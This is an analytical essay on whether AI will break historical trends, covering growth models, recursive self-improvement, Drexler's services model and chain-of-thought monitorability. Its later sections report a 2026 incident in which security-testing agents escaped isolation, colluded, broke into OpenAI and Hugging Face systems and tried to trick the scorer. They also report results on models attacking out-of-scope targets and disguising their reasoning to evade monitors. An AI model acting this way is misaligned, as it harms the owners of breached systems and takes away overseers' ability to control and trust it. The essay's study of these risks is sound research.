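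We can't tell from either rate whether a jump will matter. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years. Jumps were also much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Smooth progress can also surprise people who weren't following it. A commenter on Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan, whose rulers saw only the result.

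Grace also found that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Printing and hybrid corn similarly put their own fields on a faster path. The record therefore gives a good deal of support to the claim that AI will break narrow trends, but much less to the claim that it will break the growth trend of the whole economy.

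### The precedent that favours a break

World economic growth has itself sped up, though, and by an enormous amount. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an explanation that uses no new feature at all. More people have more ideas. An idea can be used by everyone at once, so a bigger population makes technology improve faster. Better technology lets the land feed more people, who have more ideas in turn. If the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size P, then

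dP/dt = aP²

where a is a constant. Ordinary exponential growth doubles at regular intervals. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in step with population from prehistory until the middle of the twentieth century. He also had a natural experiment, because rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut several landmasses off from each other. If he was right, the ones with room for more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. Around 1500, the Old World had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania, the population had died out. The ancient population figures are rough guesses and the comparison covers only a handful of landmasses, but the ordering fits his theory.

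The acceleration then stopped. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. As people grew richer, they chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more inventors. If AI could do research, that link might return, since the income from new ideas would buy more computers to run more AI researchers. On this reading, AI would restore an old feature of the economy rather than introduce a new one, and a forecaster could expect faster growth while taking the outside view.

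Hanson divides much the same history into eras of steady growth separated by abrupt transitions. He estimates that the foraging population doubled only about every 250,000 years, that the move to farming sped up growth nearly 300-fold, and that the move to industry sped it up nearly 60-fold. We can infer little about the size or timing of a third transition from two that differ so much. Kremer's version seems more useful because it has a mechanism, so we can ask whether AI would supply the missing part.

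Other accelerating curves have failed as forecasts. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and concluded that technological progress would be "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Grace found that the Royal Navy's biggest ships grew along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was built within a decade or two of that date, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Kremer's equation failed in much the same way a century later. An accelerating trend is evidence of a feedback loop, but each of these loops reached a limit that the curve did not show.

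### Whether AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for treating AI as an ordinary technology. They divide its path into four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of methods, the development of products, their adoption by users, and the slower adjustment of organisations and laws. Electric motors barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars, which also improve by practice, have taken over two decades to develop because crashes are dangerous.

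In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They reject the common reading that they predict AI's abilities will stall, so they don't think a disappointing model supports their view or an impressive one refutes it. They also deny that recursive improvement is the deciding issue in the dispute. They think an AI that improves its own design would still have to wait for regulators, customers and experiments in the outside world.

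Narayanan restated the case in a July 2026 conference keynote, which the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The first claim is a larger concession than the guide's, because it accepts recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to the base rate, which is what people who make that novelty claim have been asking for. The second keeps the argument about slow adoption in place.

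In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens replies that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "the effects will be gradual" to "AI is continuous with past technology", which doesn't follow. Slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and we can infer little from it about what they are adopting. The blogger grants that the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

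This reply is correct, and Narayanan's own comparisons support it. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he put AI perhaps on the scale of electricity or the various industrial revolutions. Electricity left the long-run growth rate about where it was. The first industrial revolution took generations to spread, and it is also one of Hanson's two great breaks. A reference class that includes both is a reason to expect adoption to take decades, but not to expect growth to stay at a few percent afterward. The speed of adoption still matters a lot for questions with a deadline, such as whether growth will exceed 10% before 2040.

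oliviahelens is less convincing on what makes AI different. The claim is that every earlier technology complemented thinking and that AI is the first to imitate it. But "computer" was once a job title, and electronic computers did away with the job by doing the same arithmetic. Machines have replaced one kind of thinking before, and most of the people who did it found other work to do. What AI would add is breadth, so that no other kind of thinking is left to move to. That is general cognitive capability again, and it is the premise in dispute.

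### When only the combination is new

If each feature has a precedent, a defender of the novelty claims can answer that no earlier technology had all of them together. This is a serious argument because, in Pollock's terms, several features can each leave the probability of an outcome unchanged but together change it a great deal. For example, sulphur, charcoal and saltpetre are each fairly harmless, and someone who tested them one by one would not learn that mixing them makes an explosive.

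The precedents suggest how that might happen, because each lacked something that another had. Printing presses could copy books but not the people who read them. Corn breeders had a method of inventing, but training another breeder took years. Chip-design software improved the chips it ran on, but only as fast as the supply of engineers allowed. In every case, people limited the pace. An AI that could both do research and run in many copies would remove that limit, which neither ability could do alone.

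Any technology is unique if the list of features is long enough. Twenty yes-or-no features can be combined in about a million ways, far more than there have been major technologies, so nearly every technology will have its own combination. Having a unique combination is therefore not evidence that a technology will depart from base rates. In 1876, the telephone became the first device to combine carrying live speech for miles, requiring no knowledge of reading or code, and letting people in separate houses interrupt each other, but it didn't noticeably change economic growth.

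Gunpowder differs from the telephone in having a mechanism that needs every one of the listed features. For fast growth, the mechanism is AI that does research, in as many copies as people can pay for, with some of the results used to improve AI. Opacity plays no part in this mechanism, and doing research already includes agency. The combination therefore counts as one reason, which replaces the separate features instead of adding to them. Its one weak point is that AI may be able to do most of a researcher's work but not all of it. People would then still limit the pace of research, and the records of print, corn and chips would apply.

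## Automated invention, copying and recursive improvement as one growth model

AI that did research, ran in many copies and helped to improve itself would form a feedback loop. Whether the loop sped up or slowed down would depend on a few quantities that economists already try to measure. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research improves technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what happens to this equation when AI supplies the researchers.

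### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. Here it is AI's efficiency, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ, which is at most 1, reflects how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
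- β, which is above 0, reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). This rate falls as A rises, so growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays fixed.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4 (both figures are invented). With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the exponent were 1, efficiency would double at regular intervals. Because it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, here by about a third. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about twelve years. All ten take 47 years and make AI about a thousand times as efficient.

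Now let AI do the research. This is the claim about automated invention, and it changes what L stands for. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, because a system that needs half the computing power can run in twice as many copies. This is the claim about copying. So L = C·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

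The exponent on A is now 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling again takes one year, the tenth takes about six and a half months. All ten together take seven and a half years, even if the company buys no more computers.

Recursive improvement follows from two assumptions already in the model, that AI can do AI research and that more efficient AI can run in more copies. The AI systems doing the research run on the technology they are improving, so each improvement increases their number.

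The researchers in this example become more numerous but not cleverer, which is why Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. This matters for the novelty claims because the loop only requires AI to be as good as people at AI research.

The loop speeds up only if λ is greater than β, which makes the exponent 1+λ−β greater than 1. If β were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the exponent would be 0.8, and each doubling would take longer than the last even with AI doing all the research. An intelligence explosion therefore requires extra researchers to speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines is true only if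 this condition holds.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the comparison with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double AI's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over one. If this second pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

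Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the last. Forethought, a research group, therefore asks how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress accelerates if this figure, the return to research, is above 1. In Jones's symbols it is roughly λ divided by β, or 1.25 in the invented example.

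The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, meaning the industry needed about eighteen times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

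This figure is evidence for an explosion, though people often take it as evidence against one. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and the transistor count doubled more than twenty times, so the return was about 5. Forethought gives similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, but warns that they may be somewhat too high. Chip progress still held steady, because faster chips did not supply the industry with more engineers. Returns look much lower in other fields. Thorstad notes that each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A forecaster can't apply one field's figure to another, so the estimates that matter are those for AI software.

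Those estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the return for image recognition at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised the estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4, because the measurements miss new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains all came while computing power was also growing. Both adjustments are guesses, and together they are larger than the estimate's distance from the threshold of 1.

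In a newer estimate, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that AI's training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1, the threshold. They list other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when later stages of development are included. With the same growth in effort, those would give returns from about 0.4 to 2.1. We don't yet know whether λ is greater than β for AI.

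### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, led by an economist at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, avoid some of this difficulty by measuring the loop as a whole. They ask whether AI would produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. This acceleration could be temporary, so it is a more modest outcome than an explosion that never stops.

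Their tool is the *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If 10% more fertiliser gives a farm about 5% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is about 0.5. When one change causes a second and the second causes a third, the elasticities multiply. The AI loop has three steps:

1. More capable AI adds to research effort.
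2. More research effort makes AI more efficient.
3. More efficient AI is more capable.

Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, so one weak step can hold back the whole loop. For the second step, the paper uses the return of about 1. For the third, it measures capability on an index that combines many AI tests into a single score. Past models suggest an elasticity of about 6.5 between efficiency and the exponential of this score, which means that tripling AI's efficiency adds about seven points. The first elasticity must therefore exceed about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5), so each additional point has to make research a little over 15% more productive. The seven points from one tripling of efficiency would then roughly triple research effort, which is about what the next tripling requires.

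Hardly any direct evidence exists on that first step, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from recent history. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the loop's threshold of 15%, which would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

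The difference between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% a point. But an average since early 2025 can hide a much larger effect from the most recent points. The 15% threshold could also be wrong. If the return to research were 2.1 instead of 1, each point would have to add only about 7%, and the 9% estimate would be enough. The calculation is most useful for showing the need to measure how much more research people get done with each new model.

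Fast progress by itself doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by comparing how much each gain in ability helps later research with how much harder the next gain becomes. A laboratory below it can still advance quickly by spending more, and one just above it may show nothing unusual for some time. Burtsev also finds that because laboratories' improvements help one another, they can pass the threshold together even if none would alone, which surveys of one company's staff could miss.

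### A loop that runs on narrow capability

The loop needs AI that is good at AI research, and general cognitive capability is not part of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI's own algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at AI research while remaining mediocre at running a business or treating patients.

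This is plausible because an AI system can check many improvements to AI by itself. It can change a training program, run it and see whether it finishes sooner. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good, and the answer may still be unclear. Cunningham and colleagues expect mathematics and much of programming to speed up along with AI research, because their answers are also easy to check.

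A forecast about AI's own abilities therefore requires only narrow progress. A forecast about world output also requires narrow progress to lead to broad progress. That might happen if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples, since this would help in nearly every job. But this is an extra step, and someone could accept the growth model and still expect the economy to grow at its usual few percent a year.

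Narrow ability could also make the acceleration brief. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on a part that AI can improve and half on a part that it can't. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for the first part to nothing, the run becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations growth spurts. They also discuss a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early on, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, sooner than those of human contributors. That result rests on a single run of the agents and a rough estimate of the cost of human labour, so it is weak evidence about how agents would do on a larger problem or with a better model.

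### Computing power and time

In the formula L = C·A, AI researchers need computing power only to think, but in practice they also need it for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers will mostly wait for computing power. In the extreme case, adding researchers does not speed up research, so λ is effectively zero and the exponent falls to 1−β, the same as with a fixed human staff.

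How close AI research is to that extreme is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how far labour can replace experiments, but their findings were inconclusive. Forethought gives several reasons to think that researchers could work around the shortage:

- More efficient training makes each experiment cheaper, so the same computers can run more of them.
- Small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its computing power.
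- A large AI workforce could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear.

The main difficulty with these replies is that some discoveries may help only at a large scale. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues find convincing, shows that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. If this is inherent to how algorithms work, progress with a fixed number of computers will eventually stall. But researchers may have found large-scale improvements because they were looking for them, while their companies kept buying more chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for improvements that don't require more. I don't see how the historical record can separate these explanations, because computing power grew throughout.

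The supply of computers can also grow. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger version of their model and expect it to work more slowly than the software loop. Local opposition can slow it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

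Even with unlimited computing power, each trip round the loop takes time. Ord calls this the *generation time* and thinks earlier models left it out. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain started helping the researchers at once. But a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can work on the next one.

The difference matters most for predictions of infinite growth. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who kept doubling the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so speed would become infinite after four years. The total time is finite only because the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least, say, a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen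 before any given date, so speed can't become infinite by then, no matter how much each round adds.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Prompts and other software around a model can change in seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months, and designing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since a company can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. Both may be right, because a company could shorten its training runs a great deal before reaching the minimum.

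A minimum generation time is a strong objection to a literal singularity but only a weak one to very fast change, so it matters less for most forecasts. Whether world output will grow by more than 10% in some year before 2040, for example, doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite. As Ord says, if AI made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

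### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes five objections to the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

He first objects that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence. The objection is sound, but it restates the base rate, so a forecaster who starts from a low base rate has already given it full weight.

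The other four objections are about particular parts of the growth model. One is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad points out that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it remains when AI works on them instead of people. He is right, and β stays in the equation when AI takes over. He adds that even slightly diminishing returns compound into a very large effect over many rounds of improvement. But the number of researchers compounds too. In the invented example, ten doublings of efficiency make further progress 16 times harder, while the larger workforce speeds it up 32 times. Which effect is larger depends on λ and β, and the objection doesn't establish their values.

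Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This limit would end an explosion early if the remaining tenth never shrank. But Ord thinks a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress each year. So even with this limit, progress could accelerate far more than the history of technology would lead a forecaster to expect.

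Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as energy, the cost of chip factories and the size of atoms. Everyone in this debate seems to accept that progress will stop somewhere, but they disagree about how far away the limit is. Forethought sees no reason for it to lie just above human level, because people were merely the first animals clever enough to do science. That is a reasonable argument against assuming a low limit, though it doesn't show that today's methods could get near a high one.

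His last objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains. A defender of the growth model can reply that this result depends on the scale. Ord explains that the Elo ratings used in chess are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. Progress that is linear in Elo points is therefore exponential in the odds. Thorstad anticipates a reply like this and asks for a measure of intelligence on which the large numbers mean something. The best answer so far is to measure research instead of intelligence, as Cunningham and colleagues do when they ask how much more work each point on the index allows.

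Thorstad's objections are much more effective against the hypothesis he is attacking than against shorter periods of acceleration. He needs only one of the limits to take effect before AI is orders of magnitude beyond us, and at least one probably will. A forecaster asking about the next fifteen years needs to know whether they take effect early, and Thorstad offers much less evidence for that. He is right that one favourable observation can't show that growth will continue. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically, because the long-run outcome depends on parts of the curve that nobody has seen yet. The same is true of unfavourable observations, so an estimate of 9% today can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration later.

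### One argument with three parts

Some of those who expect the fastest change say openly how much depends on this loop. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls this the group's "biggest disagreement" with them. The group agrees with them that AI's share of AI research will rise gradually, but still expects the resulting growth to be extremely fast.

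Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on slow adoption instead. AI Futures Project has some evidence on adoption that doesn't depend on the loop, such as a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that AI companies will adopt their own systems without the delays found in hospitals. But it expects very capable AI to help overcome slower obstacles, such as regulation and building factories, and that part of its case for fast adoption does depend on the loop. A forecaster who has already counted the loop as a reason to expect very capable AI should not count that part as a separate reason to distrust the record of slow adoption.

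The same is true of the three novelty claims that make up the loop. With the invented figures, the exponent on A is 1.1 when all three hold, and taking away any one of them brings it back to 0.6:

- **If people still do the research,** the number of researchers doesn't rise as AI improves.
- **If AI does the research but nobody can run more copies of it,** there is one large gain when AI takes over, but the number of researchers is then fixed again.
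- **If the copies all work on medicines instead of AI,** medicine gets far more researchers, but AI improves only as fast as its human developers can manage.

A forecaster who finds each of the three claims moderately persuasive should not multiply three likelihood ratios together, because the conclusion depends on all three claims and can't be more probable than the least probable of them. It would be just as wrong to give the whole argument the weight that one part has alone. Copying may do little for economic growth by itself, but when AIs do AI research, it lets a more efficient AI run as a larger number of researchers.

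Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all AI research by some date and, if it can, a 50% chance that λ will be greater than β after allowing for the shortage of computers. She should then put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration at about 25%, leaving aside the slower loop through revenue. The fact that software is easy to copy shouldn't change this figure, because she had already assumed it. If good experiments raised her second estimate to 80%, the figure would rise to 40%. To forecast world output, she would still have to multiply by the chance that progress in AI research spreads to the rest of the economy in time.

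## Whether agency and opacity follow from capability

The growth model leaves out opacity, and it includes agency only because research takes many steps. Both features matter more for other forecasts, such as whether AI will cause serious accidents and whether people will be able to stop a system from doing something they don't want. Someone who already expects very capable AI should count agency and opacity as further reasons for worry only if they wouldn't come with that capability anyway.

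### Services instead of an agent

Writers on AI risk have often imagined one very intelligent system that has its own goal and rewrites itself to pursue it better. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could do everything such a system could without anyone building one. At the time, companies mostly used AI for services that each did one kind of task, such as translation or image recognition. Drexler reasoned that if developers kept automating tasks, they would also automate AI research, including the development of new services. If a collection of services could produce a new one for any job, the collection would be general even if each service were narrow.

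His main example is translation. An excellent translator might need to know a great deal of psychology, history and engineering, because people write about all of them. But the job is still to turn one text into another. If developers train a system to do this well and with little computation, it uses that computation on the text it is translating, and the job doesn't require it to plan for next year.

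Drexler's argument depends on separating intelligence from goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent system might have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a system might equally well have a small goal that it can finish in a few hours. A system with open-ended aims for the distant future has reason to protect itself and to acquire money and computers, since these help with nearly any such aim. Drexler argues that a system with a bounded task need not do any of this.

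Drexler still expects companies to build agents, as one product among many. He accepts that some AI will work through many steps without direction, which is all agency means here. He denies that such AI needs open-ended goals, or that companies would gain much from an agent that rewrites itself. If he is right, a forecaster can expect general cognitive capability and still reject the more alarming versions of the agency claim.

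### What customers buy

One reply to Drexler is that customers want agents. A company that needs a warehouse would rather have someone get it built than commission forty services and fit the results together. A person could still make the decisions while AI did the analysis. But if AI did nearly all the thinking behind each decision, that person would be like a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive but doesn't run the company.

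Another reply is that some jobs don't divide into short tasks. Getting a drug from the laboratory to approval can take a decade, and each trial's results change the next step, so nobody can list the tasks in advance. Someone has to keep the overall goal in mind throughout. Drexler's model works best if most valuable jobs are more like translating a contract than developing a drug, and whether they are is probably the main source of disagreement between him and his critics.

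The market has largely supported the first reply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offered the larger of two new models for customers' "hardest projects". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives building a valuation workbook and drafting an investment memo as examples. In both, the model first decides which figures to take from the source files. The same model does legal and design work, so customers are buying something more general than Drexler's separate services. However, a version that OpenAI configured for lawyers scored higher on legal assignments than the general one, which gives some support to his preference for specialists.

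These sales don't settle whether the second reply is right, because writing an investment memo is a bounded task and a much shorter one than running the fund that requested it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an accident tested Drexler's claim that a bounded task gives an AI no need to gather resources. OpenAI was evaluating several models on difficult computer-security problems, using agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, without being told to, the agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

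Each agent had only one problem to solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the set, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers in other people's systems. Some stopped working on their own problem and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages over a week, and that 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

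A bounded goal therefore did not keep the agents within bounds. An agent that can't finish a small task may have as much use for extra access as one with a large goal. Drexler had also argued that collusion among AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. OpenAI's security staff accidentally disrupted the agents' collusion when they rebuilt a shared system in early July, but the agents were exchanging messages again within days. Some agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from copying private data, but the attack continued.

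Drexler's view can be partly defended, because his services have limited resources as well as limited goals. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort and ran with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise its surroundings while working on the same problems, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. This is the company's own figure, and Greenblatt notes that the outside investigators examined neither the safeguards nor OpenAI's report. If the figure is even roughly right, equally capable agents can behave very differently depending on how people instruct and supervise them.

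It is harder to tell whether more capable agents overstep more often. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes simulated security tasks in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded how often models completed an attack on targets outside their assignment. GPT-5.5 never did, though it was given a smaller set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

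Both findings could be true. The rate of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds, so a more skilful model can complete more attacks without being more inclined to overstep. Someone forecasting accidents needs the rate of completed attacks. That rate varied even for Astra, which completed far fewer attacks when its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope.

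### Opacity comes from training

Developers train a neural network instead of writing the rules it follows. They start with a large set of random numbers, called weights, and an algorithm adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples to improve the network's answers. The finished network is a long list of numbers with no explanation of why they work.

Very weak networks are opaque too. By the late 1990s banks were reading cheques with networks of roughly 60,000 weights, which could recognise written characters and do nothing else. Nobody could have said what most of those weights were for. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a tiny network did clock arithmetic in which the count returns to zero at 113. It had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle. A schoolchild could do the sums, but it took expert analysis to find out how the network did them.

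A program can also be capable without being opaque. IBM's engineers wrote the program for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. When Deep Blue made a strange rook move in the first game of the match, they traced the move to a bug.

In 2019, Drexler described deep learning, the method behind today's AI, as opaque and thought it might remain so. He argued that people could still control an opaque component by restricting the information and resources it received. OpenAI relied on such restrictions in July 2026, but they failed because the agents found faults in the software that enforced them. Drexler's argument still shows that opacity need not mean a loss of control, provided that the restrictions hold.

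So opacity would exist even if AI never reached general cognitive capability, and a very capable AI built by some other method might not be opaque.

### Whether capable models are harder to read

Opacity could still get worse as models improve. Researchers have two main ways to find out what a model is doing. They can trace the calculations inside the network or read the reasoning the model writes down.

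In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers' tracing method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but it did work on a commercial model, a much harder case than clock arithmetic. Tools for tracing calculations have improved along with the models, and we can't tell from these results which is improving faster.

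Many newer models work through a problem in ordinary language before answering, which has made some capable models easier to follow than the weaker ones before them. Researchers call this written record a *chain of thought*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended checking it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

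Results from early 2026 were reassuring. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities tested whether models could change their written reasoning on request, such as by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their working. A model that can't do this would presumably have trouble disguising its intentions. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. OpenAI announced the study in March under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

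Six months later, the results had changed. On a test of this kind, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express. OpenAI acknowledged in September that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down anything incriminating. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

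A few models from one company can't show that capability is the cause, because OpenAI also changed other things. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, explains that Astra does part of its reasoning in repeated internal steps that produce no text. Studies have found that this design can match an ordinary one with 50% to 90% less computing power, so a company has a strong commercial reason to use it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning readable. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design.

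The company's later research supports both explanations. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This links opacity directly to capability, but some design changes also make models more opaque. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models can both give models more control over what they write. However, the March study found that one form of reinforcement learning reduced that control more than tenfold, so the effect probably depends on how developers use it.

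OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, but calls its two measures imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that wrote out long reasoning could sometimes match a larger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so how readable a model's reasoning is depends partly on how much computing power a company is willing to use.

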